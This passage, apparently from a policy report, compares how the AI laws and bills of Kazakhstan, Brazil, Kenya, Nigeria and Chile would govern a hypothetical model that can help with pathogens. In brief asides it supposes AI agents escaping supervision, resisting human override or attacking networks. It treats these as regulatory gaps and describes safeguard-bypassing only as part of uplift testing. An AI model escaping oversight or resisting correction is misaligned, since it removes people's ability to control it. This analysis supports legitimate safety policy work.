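The law classifies systems by their autonomy, which the EU Act does not do. In a low-autonomy system, a person always makes the final choice. A medium-autonomy system makes decisions that a person can correct or cancel. In a high-autonomy system, such correction is "completely excluded or technically impossible".

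The definition of high-autonomy systems covers those *designed* to decide without human correction, so an AI agent that escaped its developer's intended supervision would not obviously qualify. Owners do not have to test whether people would remain able to stop a system that they can normally stop. The law also sets no requirements for the high-autonomy class, leaving them to other legislation.

One candidate for that legislation is the Senate of Kazakhstan's *Қазақстан Республикасының кейбір заңнамалық актілеріне цифрландыру, дербес деректерді қорғау* (2026), a law of 24 June 2026. Its title mentions digitalisation, personal data, road traffic and advanced transport technology, which suggests that it concerns vehicles more than general-purpose models.

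Kazakhstan's operative rule on autonomy concerns automated decisions about individuals. A companion act, Kazakhstan's *On amendments and additions to some legislative acts* (2025), prohibits automated processing of personal data that changes someone's rights or legitimate interests, unless the person consents or another law allows it. People can object, and the organisation must consider the objection within three working days. This could help a rejected job applicant, but it does not cover an AI agent attacking a computer network.

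Article 8 requires owners, holders and users to keep "continuous control" over a system, each according to their role. A court might apply this to a runaway agent, but the article does not specify any technical measures. According to kt.kz's *Tokayev signs law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the president's press service described AI as "a tool used by humans to accomplish specific tasks". The law's approach to autonomy is consistent with that view, since it holds people responsible for AI systems but gives little attention to systems they might be unable to control.

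### Kazakhstan's duty to manage misuse

The law defines an AI model as a software product "developed to perform specialized tasks", which is almost the opposite of the EU's general-purpose model. It defines an AI system as something that runs on such models. This probably includes general chatbots, since a general model performs many specialised tasks, but a developer could argue that they fall outside the law. The government body in charge of AI can settle the matter when it approves the criteria for what counts as an AI system.

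Two rules affect how developers train models, regardless of how the models are later used. Article 23 allows training on copyrighted works only if the author has not prohibited it in machine-readable form. The companion act bans building databases by indiscriminately extracting personal data from public sources, which could affect a developer that collects web pages as training data. Both rules protect authors or privacy, and neither addresses safety.

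Article 18 is the closest thing in Kazakhstan's law to a model-level safety duty. It requires owners and holders to manage a system's risks throughout its life, update their assessment at least once a year, and consider "foreseeable misuse" as well as the intended purpose. This duty covers every system, including an ordinary chatbot, while the EU AI Act imposes a similar one only for high-risk systems.

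The bans in Article 17 strengthen Article 18. They prohibit creating or operating systems in Kazakhstan that have certain "functional capabilities", including producing results that Kazakh law forbids. Owners who identify a risk of this kind must act immediately, shutting the system down if necessary. If Kazakh law forbids instructions for making a biological weapon, the pathogen result could trigger this duty before anyone is harmed.

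The authorities are unlikely to apply the ban so literally, because that would prohibit most capable chatbots. Almost any of them can produce something illegal, such as a defamatory letter. Article 18 also applies to a finished system and its owner, not to a model and its maker. It does not require adversarial testing or notice to the state, and the duty to act immediately begins only when the owner has identified the risk.

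### The example model in Kazakhstan

The bank and the recruitment firm own the products they build, so they must assess foreseeable misuse, but they do not know about the pathogen result. The developer of the example model knows about it but may not count as an owner under the law. It might qualify as the owner of its paid online service, but it could argue that it created and operates the service outside Kazakhstan.

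Khamidullina and Greshnikov identify the same uncertainty. The law does not define developers, distributors or integrators, or clearly distinguish foreign suppliers such as OpenAI from the local firms that build on their models. They think a developer would still be liable on general grounds, according to its role, but they consider it "virtually impossible" under current law to prove a particular programmer's or owner's fault when complex machine learning causes harm.

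The recruitment tool is probably medium-risk at most, since a failure would mainly slow hiring, though Peru and the EU treat such tools as high-risk. The bank must tell customers that it uses AI, and each firm must keep documentation suited to its system's risk.

No one has to notify the state before release. High-risk systems that count as critical infrastructure must be audited, according to Khamidullina and Greshnikov. An audit is also required for owners who want their systems on an official list of trusted high-risk systems. Auditors must check for the banned functional capabilities, which gives them some reason to examine what a system can do. The example model would be audited only as part of one of those systems.

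The AI law does not require anyone to report incidents to the state. If the bank's chatbot gave a customer instructions for the pathogen, the bank might have to suspend the chatbot under Article 18, but the authorities could learn of the incident only by chance.

According to Ulitin's *Kazakhstan Introduces Fines for Misuse of Artificial Intelligence*, a new article in Kazakhstan's administrative code creates two offences. The first is failing to disclose AI-generated content. The second is using AI in a way that harms people's health or well-being or produces false, discriminatory or otherwise harmful information. The fines are small. A large company that reoffends pays 865,000 tenge, less than 2,000 US dollars. Neither offence seems to cover an AI system's owner who ignores a known risk before it causes harm.

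In June 2026, Khamidullina and Greshnikov still wrote about enforcement mainly as a future matter, and contrasted the courts' experience in personal data cases with their practice on AI. A broader Digital Code followed in July. Moore Kazakhstan's *Digital Code of the Republic of Kazakhstan* describes it as covering the use of AI, though the new citizens' rights it lists concern personal data.

### What each country took from the EU

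Both countries borrowed most visibly from the EU's list of bans and changed it as they did so.

| Practice | EU AI Act | Peru | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Inferring emotions | Banned at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | High-risk at work and in education, with the same exceptions | Banned without consent, unless another law allows it |
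| Predicting crime from a personality profile | Banned | Banned | Not listed |
| Real-time biometric identification in public | Police may use it for a few purposes | Police may use it to investigate a long list of crimes, including extortion and illegal mining | Allowed for broad purposes such as public order and morals |
| Autonomous lethal capability in civilian life | Not listed | Banned | Not listed |

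Peru also took the EU's approach of listing high-risk uses, but chose to treat companies more lightly. Kazakhstan took the language of risk management but kept its own way of classifying systems.

The drafters in Peru and Kazakhstan probably had access to the EU Act's chapter on general-purpose models, because some of the bans they borrowed resemble text that the EU added after the Commission's 2021 draft. That draft did not ban inferring emotions at work or predicting crime from a profile. Peru's regulation follows the adopted Act on both, including the exception for medical and safety reasons. Kazakhstan's bans on sorting people by race or political views from biometric data, and on indiscriminate collection of personal data, also resemble later additions.

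## Brazil's bill, which covers general-purpose systems

Brazil's senators, who could also draw on the adopted EU Act, included duties for general-purpose AI in their bill, PL 2338/2023, which the Senate approved on 10 December 2024. The bill is the main exception to the pattern of copying the EU's risk levels without its chapter on models. It is not yet law, and the rapporteur in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, plans to change it.

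### How the bill defines general-purpose AI

The Senate's text sets the usual risk levels based on how AI is used. Article 13 bans some practices, and Article 14 lists high-risk uses such as hiring, medical diagnosis and running power and water networks. A separate group of articles covers general-purpose and generative AI.

The definitions appear in the *Complementação de Voto*, a report that the Senate's rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, filed two days before the committee vote of 5 December 2024. It defines a general-purpose AI system as one "based on an AI model" that its developer trained on large-scale data. Such a system can perform a wide variety of tasks, including some it was not specifically built for, and other firms can integrate it into their own products. The report defines generative AI as a model intended to generate or significantly modify text, images, audio, video or code. The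 committee kept both definitions, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024). Zanatta and Rielli work for Data Privacy Brasil, a research organisation that helped draft the original bill and campaigned for it.

The bill defines systemic risk as the potential adverse effects of general-purpose and generative AI with a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights. Unlike the EU's definition, it is based on possible effects on people rather than a model's capabilities, and it has no compute threshold. This makes it harder to predict which models belong in the stricter class, but a regulator would not have to update a threshold as training methods improve.

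### Assessment and duties before release

Under Article 12, a company may assess the risk level of its AI system before putting it on the market. Gomes describes how this preliminary assessment changed from an obligation into a good practice, in the name of economic freedom. Companies that carry one out may receive lighter penalties and faster conformity assessments.

Developers of general-purpose and generative AI do not have this choice. The bill requires them to carry out a preliminary assessment of the expected level of risk, including any systemic risk. They do this themselves and don't need approval. The authorities can ask to see an assessment and can reclassify the system after hearing from the company.

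If the assessment finds systemic risk, Article 30 requires the developer to meet further conditions before offering the system commercially. The developer must describe the model, document the tests it used to identify and manage foreseeable risks, and record the risks that remain. It must also use lawfully collected data, publish a summary of the training data, and write technical documentation and instructions that other firms can understand.

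These duties are weaker than the EU's in two ways. Article 30 requires a record of tests but does not require adversarial testing or set a standard for it. It also has no equivalent of the EU's duty to protect a model against theft.

The committee also deleted a broader duty just before it voted. According to Zanatta and Rielli, the deleted text required every developer of generative AI to identify, analyse and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment, information integrity and freedom of expression before commercial release. Without it, the strongest duties apply only if a system is found to pose systemic risk, and the developer makes that assessment first.

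### Do the duties attach to systems or to models?

Brazil's bill applies mainly to AI systems, rather than to models as in the EU. Schwab and colleagues, who mapped rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, classify its definitions as describing systems. Article 4 defines a developer as someone who develops an AI *system* to put on the market or use in a service under their own name. The drafters could have written "model" there, since Article 1 uses the word when it exempts research on "systems, applications or models" before release.

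Other parts of the bill suggest that it covers models. The bill defines generative AI as a model, and the duties in Article 30 apply to generative AI as well as general-purpose systems. Another article covers developers that let other firms build services on their model through an API (an interface that lets one program use another). These developers must cooperate with those firms to reduce risks, to the extent of their own participation. That article would make little sense if the law excluded companies that supply only a model.

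The better reading of the bill is that its duties apply to systems, but that a model running on its developer's servers already counts as a system. The bill defines an AI system about as broadly as Vietnam's law does, so a hosted model that answers a bank's requests fits the definition. The developer of the example model sells access to it under its own name, so it would probably have a developer's duties in Brazil even though it does not make the bank's chatbot.

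The result is less certain for an open-weight model. A file of parameters produces nothing until someone adds software and runs it, so a foreign company that only publishes the file could argue that it has not developed a system. If that argument succeeded, the Brazilian firm that downloads the file and builds a product would be the developer. The argument does not arise under EU law, which regulates the model itself.

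The bill could also treat open models more leniently under Article 1, which requires regulators to create simplified regimes for "open and free standards and formats", except those considered high-risk. The exception does not mention systemic risk, so if regulators applied such a regime to open-weight models, they could relax the duties for one with dangerous capabilities. The EU, by contrast, withdraws its open-source exemptions when a model poses systemic risk.

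A local firm can also take on the developer's duties by substantially changing a system or altering its purpose. Several senators tried to remove the condition about purpose, but Gomes rejected their amendments because a new purpose can change the level of risk by itself. The recruitment firm could become a developer this way if it turns a general model into a tool for ranking applicants. It is unclear whether that would count as altering the model's purpose, since the model was built for many purposes.

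### The example model in Brazil

The bill answers all five questions at least in part, which none of the three enacted laws does.

| Question | EU AI Act, Articles 51 to 55 | Brazil's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Does the law name a class of models? | Yes, with a stricter class presumed above 10^25 operations | It names general-purpose systems and generative AI, with a stricter class for systemic risk |
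| Who bears the duty? | The model's provider | The system's developer, with other duties for distributors and deployers |
| What applies before release? | Notice to the Commission, evaluation and risk mitigation | Self-assessment and, for systemic risk, documentation of tests and remaining risks |
| Does a dangerous capability trigger anything? | Only indirectly, through general capability | Probably, if it could seriously affect fundamental rights |
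| Who reports serious incidents? | The provider of a model with systemic risk, after actual harm | Developers, distributors and deployers, including when life is at risk |

The bill's greatest advantage over the EU Act is in how it would treat the pathogen result. Brazil's constitution protects life as a fundamental right, so a realistic possibility of mass deaths should count as systemic risk under the bill. This would hold regardless of the number of training operations, so a smaller model below the EU Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk would also qualify.

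But the developer makes this judgment first and has a commercial reason to decide in its own favour. It could argue that making a pathogen also requires materials and laboratory skill, so the likely effect on anyone's rights is small. The bill doesn't mention biological weapons or loss of control, and its definition of systemic risk does not specify how probable the harm must be. Unlike in the EU, the developer would not have to notify the authorities of its model, so an official who had never heard about the test would have no particular reason to ask for the assessment.

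Even if the developer admitted the risk, Article 30 would not clearly prevent release. It requires the developer to document risks it could not remove, which implies that some will remain. Article 17 also gives companies a general duty to guarantee the security of their systems, but leaves the details to regulation. A regulator could use that duty to demand safeguards against misuse, or might accept documentation alone.

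Article 13 is less helpful than it first appears. It requires developers to take measures against the use of their systems for banned purposes, an unusual duty that applies whatever the system's risk level. One ban covers systems intended to induce people to harm their own or others' health or safety. Zanatta and Rielli give the example of an app that helps young people make harmful chemicals at home. But the ban requires an intent to induce the behaviour, and someone who already wants to make a pathogen is not induced to do so when the example model helps them.

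The bill also bans autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. This ban would have limited practical effect because Article 1 exempts systems developed and used solely for national defence. In October 2025, Data Privacy Brasil (2025) accepted that defence needs a separate regime but asked for the exemption to include due process and other legal principles.

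The two local firms would have ordinary duties under the bill. The bank would have to tell customers that they are talking to a machine. The other firm's recruitment tool would be high-risk, so the firm would have to test its reliability, keep records and guard against discrimination. Applicants could ask for an explanation and a human review.

Both firms can request information from the developer for their own risk assessments, subject to trade secret protection, while Vietnam's final law gives firms no similar right. But neither firm would think to ask about pathogens, and the developer could perhaps withhold the details as a trade secret. The developer's duty to provide clear documentation is more promising, though its stated purpose is to help other firms understand how the system works.

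### Reporting serious incidents

Article 42 requires developers, distributors and deployers to report serious security incidents to the competent authority. These include incidents that endanger life or physical integrity, interrupt critical infrastructure, or seriously damage property or the environment. They also include serious violations of fundamental rights, information integrity, freedom of expression and the democratic process. One senator tried to remove these violations from the list, calling them too ambiguous, but Gomes kept them.

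If the bank's chatbot gave a customer working instructions for the pathogen, the bank and the developer would probably both have to report it, even if the customer had not acted on them. Unlike the duty in Article 55, this one applies before any harm occurs and covers models without systemic risk.

The developer would have a weaker duty to report its own test result. As in Vietnam, a test finding is hard to classify as an incident, and the bill largely exempts research, development and testing before release, except for tests in real conditions. The bill might therefore cover an AI agent that attacked an outside network during a test, but it would not cover one that did the same in a closed simulation. The regulator would set the deadline for reports, so the bill itself does not guarantee a quick warning.

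### The regulator and its penalties

The bill creates a national system of AI regulation, the SIA. The data protection authority, the ANPD, coordinates it, while bodies such as the central bank and the health regulator supervise AI in their own sectors. According to Zanatta and Rielli, senators abandoned plans for a single central authority during 2024, partly because businesses feared concentrating power in a new agency.

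This arrangement fits the example model less well than the bank and the recruitment tool, because a general-purpose model belongs to no sector. Article 47 gives the ANPD a residual role where an economic activity has no regulator, so the ANPD would probably supervise the developer. But a sectoral regulator could claim authority over the same model once a bank or hospital used it. A November 2025 legal opinion for Data Privacy Brasil raised a possible conflict between this residual role and the power to set guidelines for the sectoral authorities.

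The ANPD's experience is in personal data, so it would need outside scientists or a specialised testing body to judge the developer's claims about pathogens. The bill provides for a committee of AI experts and scientists that could advise it, but supervising tests of a large model would take staff and access that the committee may not have.

Brazil's bill would let the authorities fine a private company up to 2 per cent of its group's revenue in Brazil, with a limit of 50 million reais per breach. The limit only matters for groups that earn more than 2.5 billion reais there. A foreign developer with 100 million reais in Brazilian sales would face a fine of at most 2 million reais, which might be less than the cost of a thorough safety evaluation. The authorities could also suspend a system's supply or operation, which is a greater threat. They could enforce a suspension through the Brazilian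 firms that use the model, even if the developer had no office in the country.

### How the duties survived the Senate

A Senate-appointed committee of jurists drafted the bill, led by Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge on Brazil's Superior Court of Justice. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced it in May 2023, a month before the European Parliament adopted its position on the EU Act. Senado Federal's *PL 2338/2023* (2023) mentioned general-purpose systems in its rules on preliminary assessment but did not give their developers separate duties. The Senate added those when it revised the bill in 2024.

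Gomes accepted an amendment from Senator Alessandro Vieira that extended the duties in Article 30 to generative AI. He partly accepted two more from Vieira, which led to the requirement for understandable technical documentation. He rejected four amendments from other senators that would have limited the duties to high-risk systems, because the text already confined the duties to systems with systemic risk.

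Those four amendments came close to removing the model duties in another way. Because a general-purpose model is not itself a hiring tool or a medical device, it could have been exempt from the duties until someone put it to a listed use. The bill would then have given the example model's developer no reason to record the pathogen result before release.

Opposition to the bill as a whole was strong. The news site Brasil de Fato reported resistance from the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), Google and Meta, and blamed lobbying by technology companies and the CNI for an earlier failure to hold the committee vote. The CNI got some protections for workers removed. Other business groups, including the banking federation Febraban and the São Paulo industry federation FIESP, supported the final text. Artists supported it because its copyright rules require AI companies to pay for protected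 works.

The dispute was mainly about copyright, jobs, online speech and the cost of compliance, and catastrophic risk does not seem to have played much part. This may have helped the general-purpose duties survive, since few people outside the affected companies had reason to fight over them. It also means that no obvious group would defend them if the Chamber decides to cut them.

The committee approved the text unanimously. According to Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs*, the full Senate passed it by a symbolic vote, which does not record each senator's position. Three senators declared their opposition. The Senate's official record shows that the text went to the Chamber on 17 March 2025.

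### The delay in the Chamber of Deputies

The Chamber set up a special committee chaired by Luísa Canziani, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. Ribeiro first expected to deliver his report by the end of 2025. In late May 2026, Folha de Pernambuco's *Relator do projeto de IA propõe deixar classificação de risco de sistemas* reported that he would remove the passages classifying AI systems by risk and leave that task to regulators. He argued that a new technology might begin as high-risk and become safer after testing and control.

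Gomes had already tried to allow for this kind of change by letting regulators add high-risk uses to the list. Ribeiro's plan goes further, because the statute would no longer classify the uses. Regulators could respond faster, but companies would not know their duties until regulators issued the rules, and a weak or slow regulator could leave the categories empty.

The effect on general-purpose AI depends on how Ribeiro makes the change. Systemic risk has its own definition, so Article 30 could remain without the list of high-risk uses. Brazil would then have statutory duties for general-purpose AI but no fixed risk levels for uses, roughly the opposite of what Vietnam enacted. But the preliminary assessment relies on the bill's risk criteria, and if Ribeiro removed those without replacing them, developers would have less guidance on when systemic risk exists. He has not publicly said he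 will delete the general-purpose duties, and the committee has not adopted a text that deletes them.

The Chamber repeatedly delayed the bill. On 28 May, its president, Hugo Motta, expected the report on 9 June and wanted a vote during 2026, according to TNOnline's *Câmara vai votar a IA, diz Motta; expectativa é apresentar o relatório*. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reported that the text was still unfinished on 9 June and that Motta said progress depended on an agreement with the Senate. By mid-July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported a further delay until after the October elections.

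No quick vote followed the elections. On 11 November, Ribeiro was still calling regulation the great challenge and arguing for flexible rules that officials could update often, according to Correio Braziliense's *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro* (2026). He also said that leaders of large AI companies were worried about losing control of the technology, which suggests some sympathy for rules on the most capable models but does not commit him to Article 30.

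In early December 2026, the committee still appeared not to have voted. On 3 December, the Chamber passed a different technology bill, PL 4675/2025, by 311 votes to 160, as Jornal do Brasil's *Câmara aprova projeto que cria regras para big techs e mercado digital* (2026) reported. That bill concerns competition in digital markets. It could require large platforms to make data portable or stop favouring their own products, but it does not address the safety of AI models.

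If the Chamber amends PL 2338, the bill must return to the Senate for final approval. The current legislature ends on 31 January 2027. Under the Chamber's rules, bills that began in the Senate carry over to the next legislature, but temporary committees do not. The next Chamber would therefore have to decide who takes over the work, and a new rapporteur could start again from the Senate's text.

The federal government sent Congress a second bill, PL 6237/2025, to give the SIA a firmer legal basis. Under Brazil's constitution, only the president may propose laws that create or reorganise federal administrative bodies, so the Senate's provisions on the SIA in PL 2338 are open to challenge. The government's bill supplements PL 2338 and does not replace its duties on developers. If Congress passed only the government's bill, the regulator would have no general-purpose duties to enforce.

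### Binding rules for courts and elections

Two sets of AI rules are already binding in Brazil. One is Resolution 615 of the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees court administration. The resolution governs how the judiciary develops and uses AI, and its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is more specific than Article 42 of the bill.

However, the CNJ has authority over the courts but not over technology companies in general. If a court used the example model to summarise cases and the system failed badly, the court would have to act under the resolution. The foreign developer would have to give the court information only if their contract required it. Courts could use their purchasing power to demand test results or quick notice of faults, but these terms would protect one customer and would not control the model's release to everyone else.

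The Superior Electoral Court (TSE) also adopted Resolution 23.755, which covers the use of AI in election campaigns. Startupi described the court's requirements for 2026 as immediate and severe for companies. They can affect an AI company whose public service delivers campaign material to voters. But these duties come from the service's role in an election, not from training a model. Neither resolution would require the example model's developer to test for dangerous capabilities or tell Brazil about the pathogen result.

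## The bills of Kenya, Nigeria and Chile

Bills in Kenya, Nigeria and Chile would place mandatory duties on AI providers, but unlike Brazil's bill, none of them sets separate duties for the makers of general-purpose models. They fall between Brazil's bill and a law such as Peru's, which lets private companies choose whether to assess the impact of their systems. Kenya's bill goes furthest of the three because it would require assessments before a high-risk system goes into use.

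### Kenya's definitions and risk levels

Senator Karen Nyamu sponsored Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill, Senate Bill No. 4 of 2026. The Senate published it on 19 February 2026 and gave it a first reading on 2 April, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026). The law firm Oraro has reproduced nearly all of the bill's clauses with comments.

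Clause 2 of Kenya's bill defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The adopted EU Act uses almost the same words but also includes developers of general-purpose AI models, which Kenya's definition does not mention.

The bill defines generative AI as a system that can produce text, images, audio, video or other content from patterns it has learned in data. The example model fits this definition, but the bill uses the term only to define "synthetic media", meaning content that shows events, speech or appearances that never happened. The definition therefore supports the bill's rules on deepfakes and places no duty on a company for training a generative model.

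Clause 25 sets four levels of risk:

| Level | Systems it covers | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Systems that pose severe threats | Banned |
| High | Systems used in critical sectors, including healthcare, education, agriculture, finance, security, employment and public administration | Assessments before deployment, annual reports and a public register |
| Limited | Systems with moderate risks | General duties only |
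| Minimal | Systems with negligible risks | General duties only |

In the EU and Vietnam, providers usually classify their own systems. In Kenya, a new AI Commissioner would classify them, using categories that the Cabinet Secretary (the minister) sets by regulation. TechCabal's *Kenya’s AI bill creates a new digital sheriff with sweeping powers* lists social scoring and cognitive manipulation among the banned systems, but clause 25 names no banned practice. A regulation could therefore define "severe threats" by capability and ban systems that give novices real help with biological weapons, or it could copy the EU's list of banned uses, which would not affect the example model.

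The high-risk level depends on the sector, so it covers more products than the EU's. The recruitment tool is high-risk because it is used in employment. The bank's chatbot would probably be high-risk too, because finance is on the list. The EU would only require that users be told the chatbot is a machine. An app that advises farmers could also qualify as high-risk.

### What clause 26 requires before deployment

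Clause 26 requires a provider or deployer of a high-risk system to carry out a general risk assessment and a human rights impact assessment before deployment. The risk assessment must lead to mitigation measures, including human oversight. The clause also requires accuracy, cybersecurity and explainable decisions. Records of training datasets, inputs, outputs and performance must go back at least five years.

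The phrase "provider or deployer" leaves the division of work unclear. The bank could assume the developer had assessed the model, while the developer could assume the bank would assess the finished chatbot. The bank would also struggle to keep records of training data it has never seen. Regulations could assign each task to the company best able to do it, but the bill does not require them to.

Two other duties apply at every level of risk. Clause 28 requires providers and deployers to tell users about a system's nature, purpose and limitations, how far it automates decisions, and what they have done about bias. Clause 32 requires anyone who designs or deploys a system to ensure that humans oversee its critical decisions and that a qualified person can override any that may affect safety or rights.

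Clause 32 of Kenya's bill comes closest to addressing loss of control. It is broader than clause 26, which covers only high-risk systems. However, the Cabinet Secretary decides which decisions count as critical, and the clause does not require anyone to test whether a system would resist being overridden.

### The Commissioner's powers and the maximum fine

The Commissioner would run an independent office that could inspect premises, systems and data after reasonable notice, demand documents, summon witnesses and issue enforcement orders. It could also carry out its own risk assessments and audits. Kenya's proposed office is one of only four with enforcement powers among the 31 bodies created specifically for AI that Schwab and colleagues counted in their twenty jurisdictions.

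The office might lack the expertise to use these powers on a large model. Its advisory committee would have two seats reserved for experts in AI ethics and human rights, but none for specialists in biology or cybersecurity. The Commissioner could hire such specialists if the budget allowed.

Clause 35 makes it an offence to deploy a high-risk system without the required risk assessment. The maximum penalty is a fine of 5 million shillings, two years in prison, or both. Directors who knew of an offence and failed to exercise due diligence are also guilty. Breaking the disclosure rules carries a fine of up to 1 million shillings or six months in prison. (As drafted, the penalties refer to offences under section 34, although the offences are in clause 35, so senators need to correct the numbering.)

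Five million shillings is about 39,000 US dollars. A company that thinks only about money compares the cost of complying with the expected penalty:

expected penalty = probability of conviction × fine

Suppose a thorough test for dangerous capabilities costs $500,000. Kenya's maximum fine is less than a tenth of that, so even certain conviction would cost a developer less than the test. If the chance of conviction were one in five, the fine would have to exceed $2.5 million, about 64 times Kenya's maximum, for the expected fine to exceed the cost of the test.

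The threat of prison could matter more to a company with managers in Kenya, but the example developer has none. The Commissioner could also impose administrative fines, in amounts to be set by regulations. As in Brazil, an order to stop using the model would probably worry the developer more than any of these fines.

### The example model in Kenya

The example model's developer would probably count as a provider. The bill does not distinguish models from systems, and it defines artificial intelligence broadly enough to include a hosted model that answers a bank's questions. The developer sells access to the model under its own name, so its argument that it supplies only a model would be weaker than in Vietnam.

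TechCabal's better argument is that the bill has no rule for companies that supply Kenya from abroad and does not require them to appoint a representative. TechCabal contrasts this with Angola, which has asserted jurisdiction over AI systems that affect its citizens, wherever the systems were developed. Kenyan officials could argue that selling a system to a Nairobi bank places it on the Kenyan market, but enforcing a judgment abroad would still be difficult.

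The regulations determine whether the developer has a duty before local use. If they treat its service as high-risk because banks and recruiters use it, clause 26 requires an assessment before deployment. The bill does not say whether deployment means the developer's launch or the bank's. The offence applies only to someone who deploys a high-risk system without the assessment, so the bank would be easier to prosecute than the developer.

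Clause 28 requires the developer to tell the bank about its service's limitations, because the bill defines a user as any person or company that interacts with a system. But the ability to explain how to make a pathogen is not obviously a limitation, so the developer could describe its model's tendency to make factual errors and leave out the pathogen result.

The Commissioner could demand the developer's test results but would first need reason to suspect they existed. The bill does not require anyone to report serious incidents. If the bank's chatbot gave a customer working instructions for the pathogen, the Commissioner might learn of it from a complaint or from a provider's annual compliance report, which could arrive months later. Schwab and colleagues found only one Kenyan provision on reporting AI incidents, a commitment in the 2025 national strategy to create a reporting channel,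 which does not yet exist.

### Nigeria's assessments and accredited auditors

Nigeria's AI rules are part of a much larger bill, the National Assembly's *National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, 2025*, which begins with electronic records, time stamps and contracts. According to Investors King's *Nigeria Set to Become One of Africa’s First AI-Regulating Economies* (2026), the bill gives regulators wider authority over data, algorithms and digital platforms.

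According to Schwab and colleagues, the bill would require providers to carry out risk assessments and would have a regulator accredit AI auditors. The minister would also publish an annual report on compliance and on the effects of AI in different sectors. Schwab and colleagues say Kenya's bill also provides for accredited auditors, but its clauses on audits assign the audits to the Commissioner's office and do not mention accreditation.

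Independent auditors would be a meaningful addition, since most countries rely on companies to assess themselves. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation and verification that Schwab and colleagues mapped, 90 involve self-assessment and only 30 allow for an independent third party, with some allowing both.

An auditor usually checks claims a company has already made. A skilled auditor could examine the evidence for a developer's claim that its model gave no meaningful help with pathogens, but if the developer never made that claim, the auditor would have nothing to check unless the regulator wrote dangerous capabilities into the audit standard. The auditor would also need the developer's cooperation. Schwab and colleagues note that even evaluators who specialise in frontier models get inconsistent access, often for days rather than weeks.

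The Nigerian bill defines generative AI by the content it produces and refers to both models and systems. This makes it harder for a developer to argue that its model falls outside the bill. A developer with no Nigerian office might still not count as a provider, depending on how regulators apply the bill.

The duty to assess risk in Nigeria's bill probably arises too late to stop a dangerous release. Schwab and colleagues identify seven jurisdictions, including Kenya but not Nigeria, whose provisions on assessing systemic risk apply before release. They also find that Nigeria's bill does not require anyone to send assessment results to an authority or report serious incidents. The developer could therefore record the pathogen result in an assessment that no Nigerian official sees.

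TechCabal describes Nigeria's proposed penalties as higher than Kenya's but gives no amount. They would have to be far higher than Kenya's to affect the example developer's decision. Even a penalty based on revenue could be too small if, like Brazil's, it were calculated only from local sales.

### Chile's definition of general-purpose systems

Chile's science ministry introduced its bill on 7 May 2024. EU negotiators had agreed on the text of the AI Act five months earlier, so the idea of separate rules for general-purpose models was already public.

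The bill recognises general-purpose AI more directly than Kenya's does. Schwab and colleagues record one definition, which describes a system that can perform a variety of tasks. It does not mention the scale of training, how advanced the system is, or whether other products are built on it. A hosted version of the example model would probably meet the definition. A file of published parameters might not, for the same reason as under Brazil's bill.

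The definition in Chile's bill does not place the most capable models in a stricter class. The bill contains a few absolute bans and four mandatory evaluation provisions, which bind providers and deployers. If Chilean regulators treated paid access to the developer's model as a system on the Chilean market, the developer could be a provider and would then have to carry out any evaluations required for the system's risk level.

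As in Nigeria, the duty to assess systemic risk does not clearly apply before release, and no one has to send the results to an authority. Schwab and colleagues write that the Brazilian, Chilean, Kenyan and Nigerian bills would together impose evaluation, risk assessment and incident reporting on providers. This contradicts their own country results for Chile and Nigeria, where they found no duty to report incidents.

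A fine in Chile would have to pass the same cost test as one in Kenya. An order blocking local customers from using the model would again be the stronger threat, if the final law let a regulator issue one.

Chile has changed how chatbots behave without passing the bill. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that the national consumer agency had issued a recommendation on AI transparency, which companies at first resisted. Chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI. The expert thought sectoral agencies could keep up with the technology better than a legislature could, though with less democratic control. This method works for behavior that customers can see on a website, but a consumer agency would have much more trouble noticing a model's hidden ability to help with weapons.

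### Assessing a use and testing a capability

All three bills require companies to assess risks, but they are less similar to the EU's rules for advanced models than they can appear because of this. Assessing a high-risk use is different from testing a model for dangerous capabilities, and the same model can do well on the first and badly on the second.

An assessment of the recruitment tool starts with the job and the people affected. Suppose the firm gives the tool applications from 1,000 women and 1,000 men with similar qualifications. The tool shortlists 190 women and 200 men, so it selects women at 95 per cent of the men's rate. The assessor might ask for a larger sample, check for bias against disabled applicants, and make sure a person reviews rejections. On this evidence, the tool could reasonably go into use.

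A capability test starts with a type of harm and asks how much the model adds to what someone could already do. One method is called human uplift testing. Researchers give two similar groups of novices the same task, such as planning a harmless laboratory procedure that requires some of the same skills as making a pathogen. One group can use the internet, and the other can use the internet and the model. Suppose 4 out of 40 people succeed in the first group and 14 out of 40 in the second:

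uplift = 14/40 − 4/40 = 35% − 10% = 25 percentage points

A difference that large would be a serious warning, even though the same model treats job applicants fairly. The recruitment firm could study thousands more applications without finding the difference.

An employment lawyer and a statistician could do much of the first exercise. The second needs biologists, secure handling of the results and, ideally, access to the model without its usual safeguards, to show what a user could do after bypassing them. The bank and the recruitment firm have only ordinary paid access to the model.

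The recruitment firm can correct a biased ranking by changing its tool or adding human review, but only the developer can reduce a dangerous capability for every customer. The developer can also test for that capability once, before release, and every country benefits. Assessments of particular uses have to be repeated locally, because applicants, employers and laws differ.

Kenya's Commissioner could issue guidelines that require providers of high-risk systems to test whether those systems can help users with weapons. Clause 26 requires the Commissioner to issue guidelines on risk management and security, and it does not limit the kinds of risk that an assessment must consider. Issuing guidelines would be quicker than amending the bill, and it might work if the Commissioner accepted a developer's existing tests instead of asking each local firm to run its own.

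But the duty would apply only if regulators classified the developer's service as high-risk. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as passing, and they would have few examples to copy. Schwab and colleagues found human uplift testing in only two documents, the EU's code of practice and the UK AI Security Institute's approach to evaluations. Most provisions that require a safety test do not set a benchmark or a threshold for failure.

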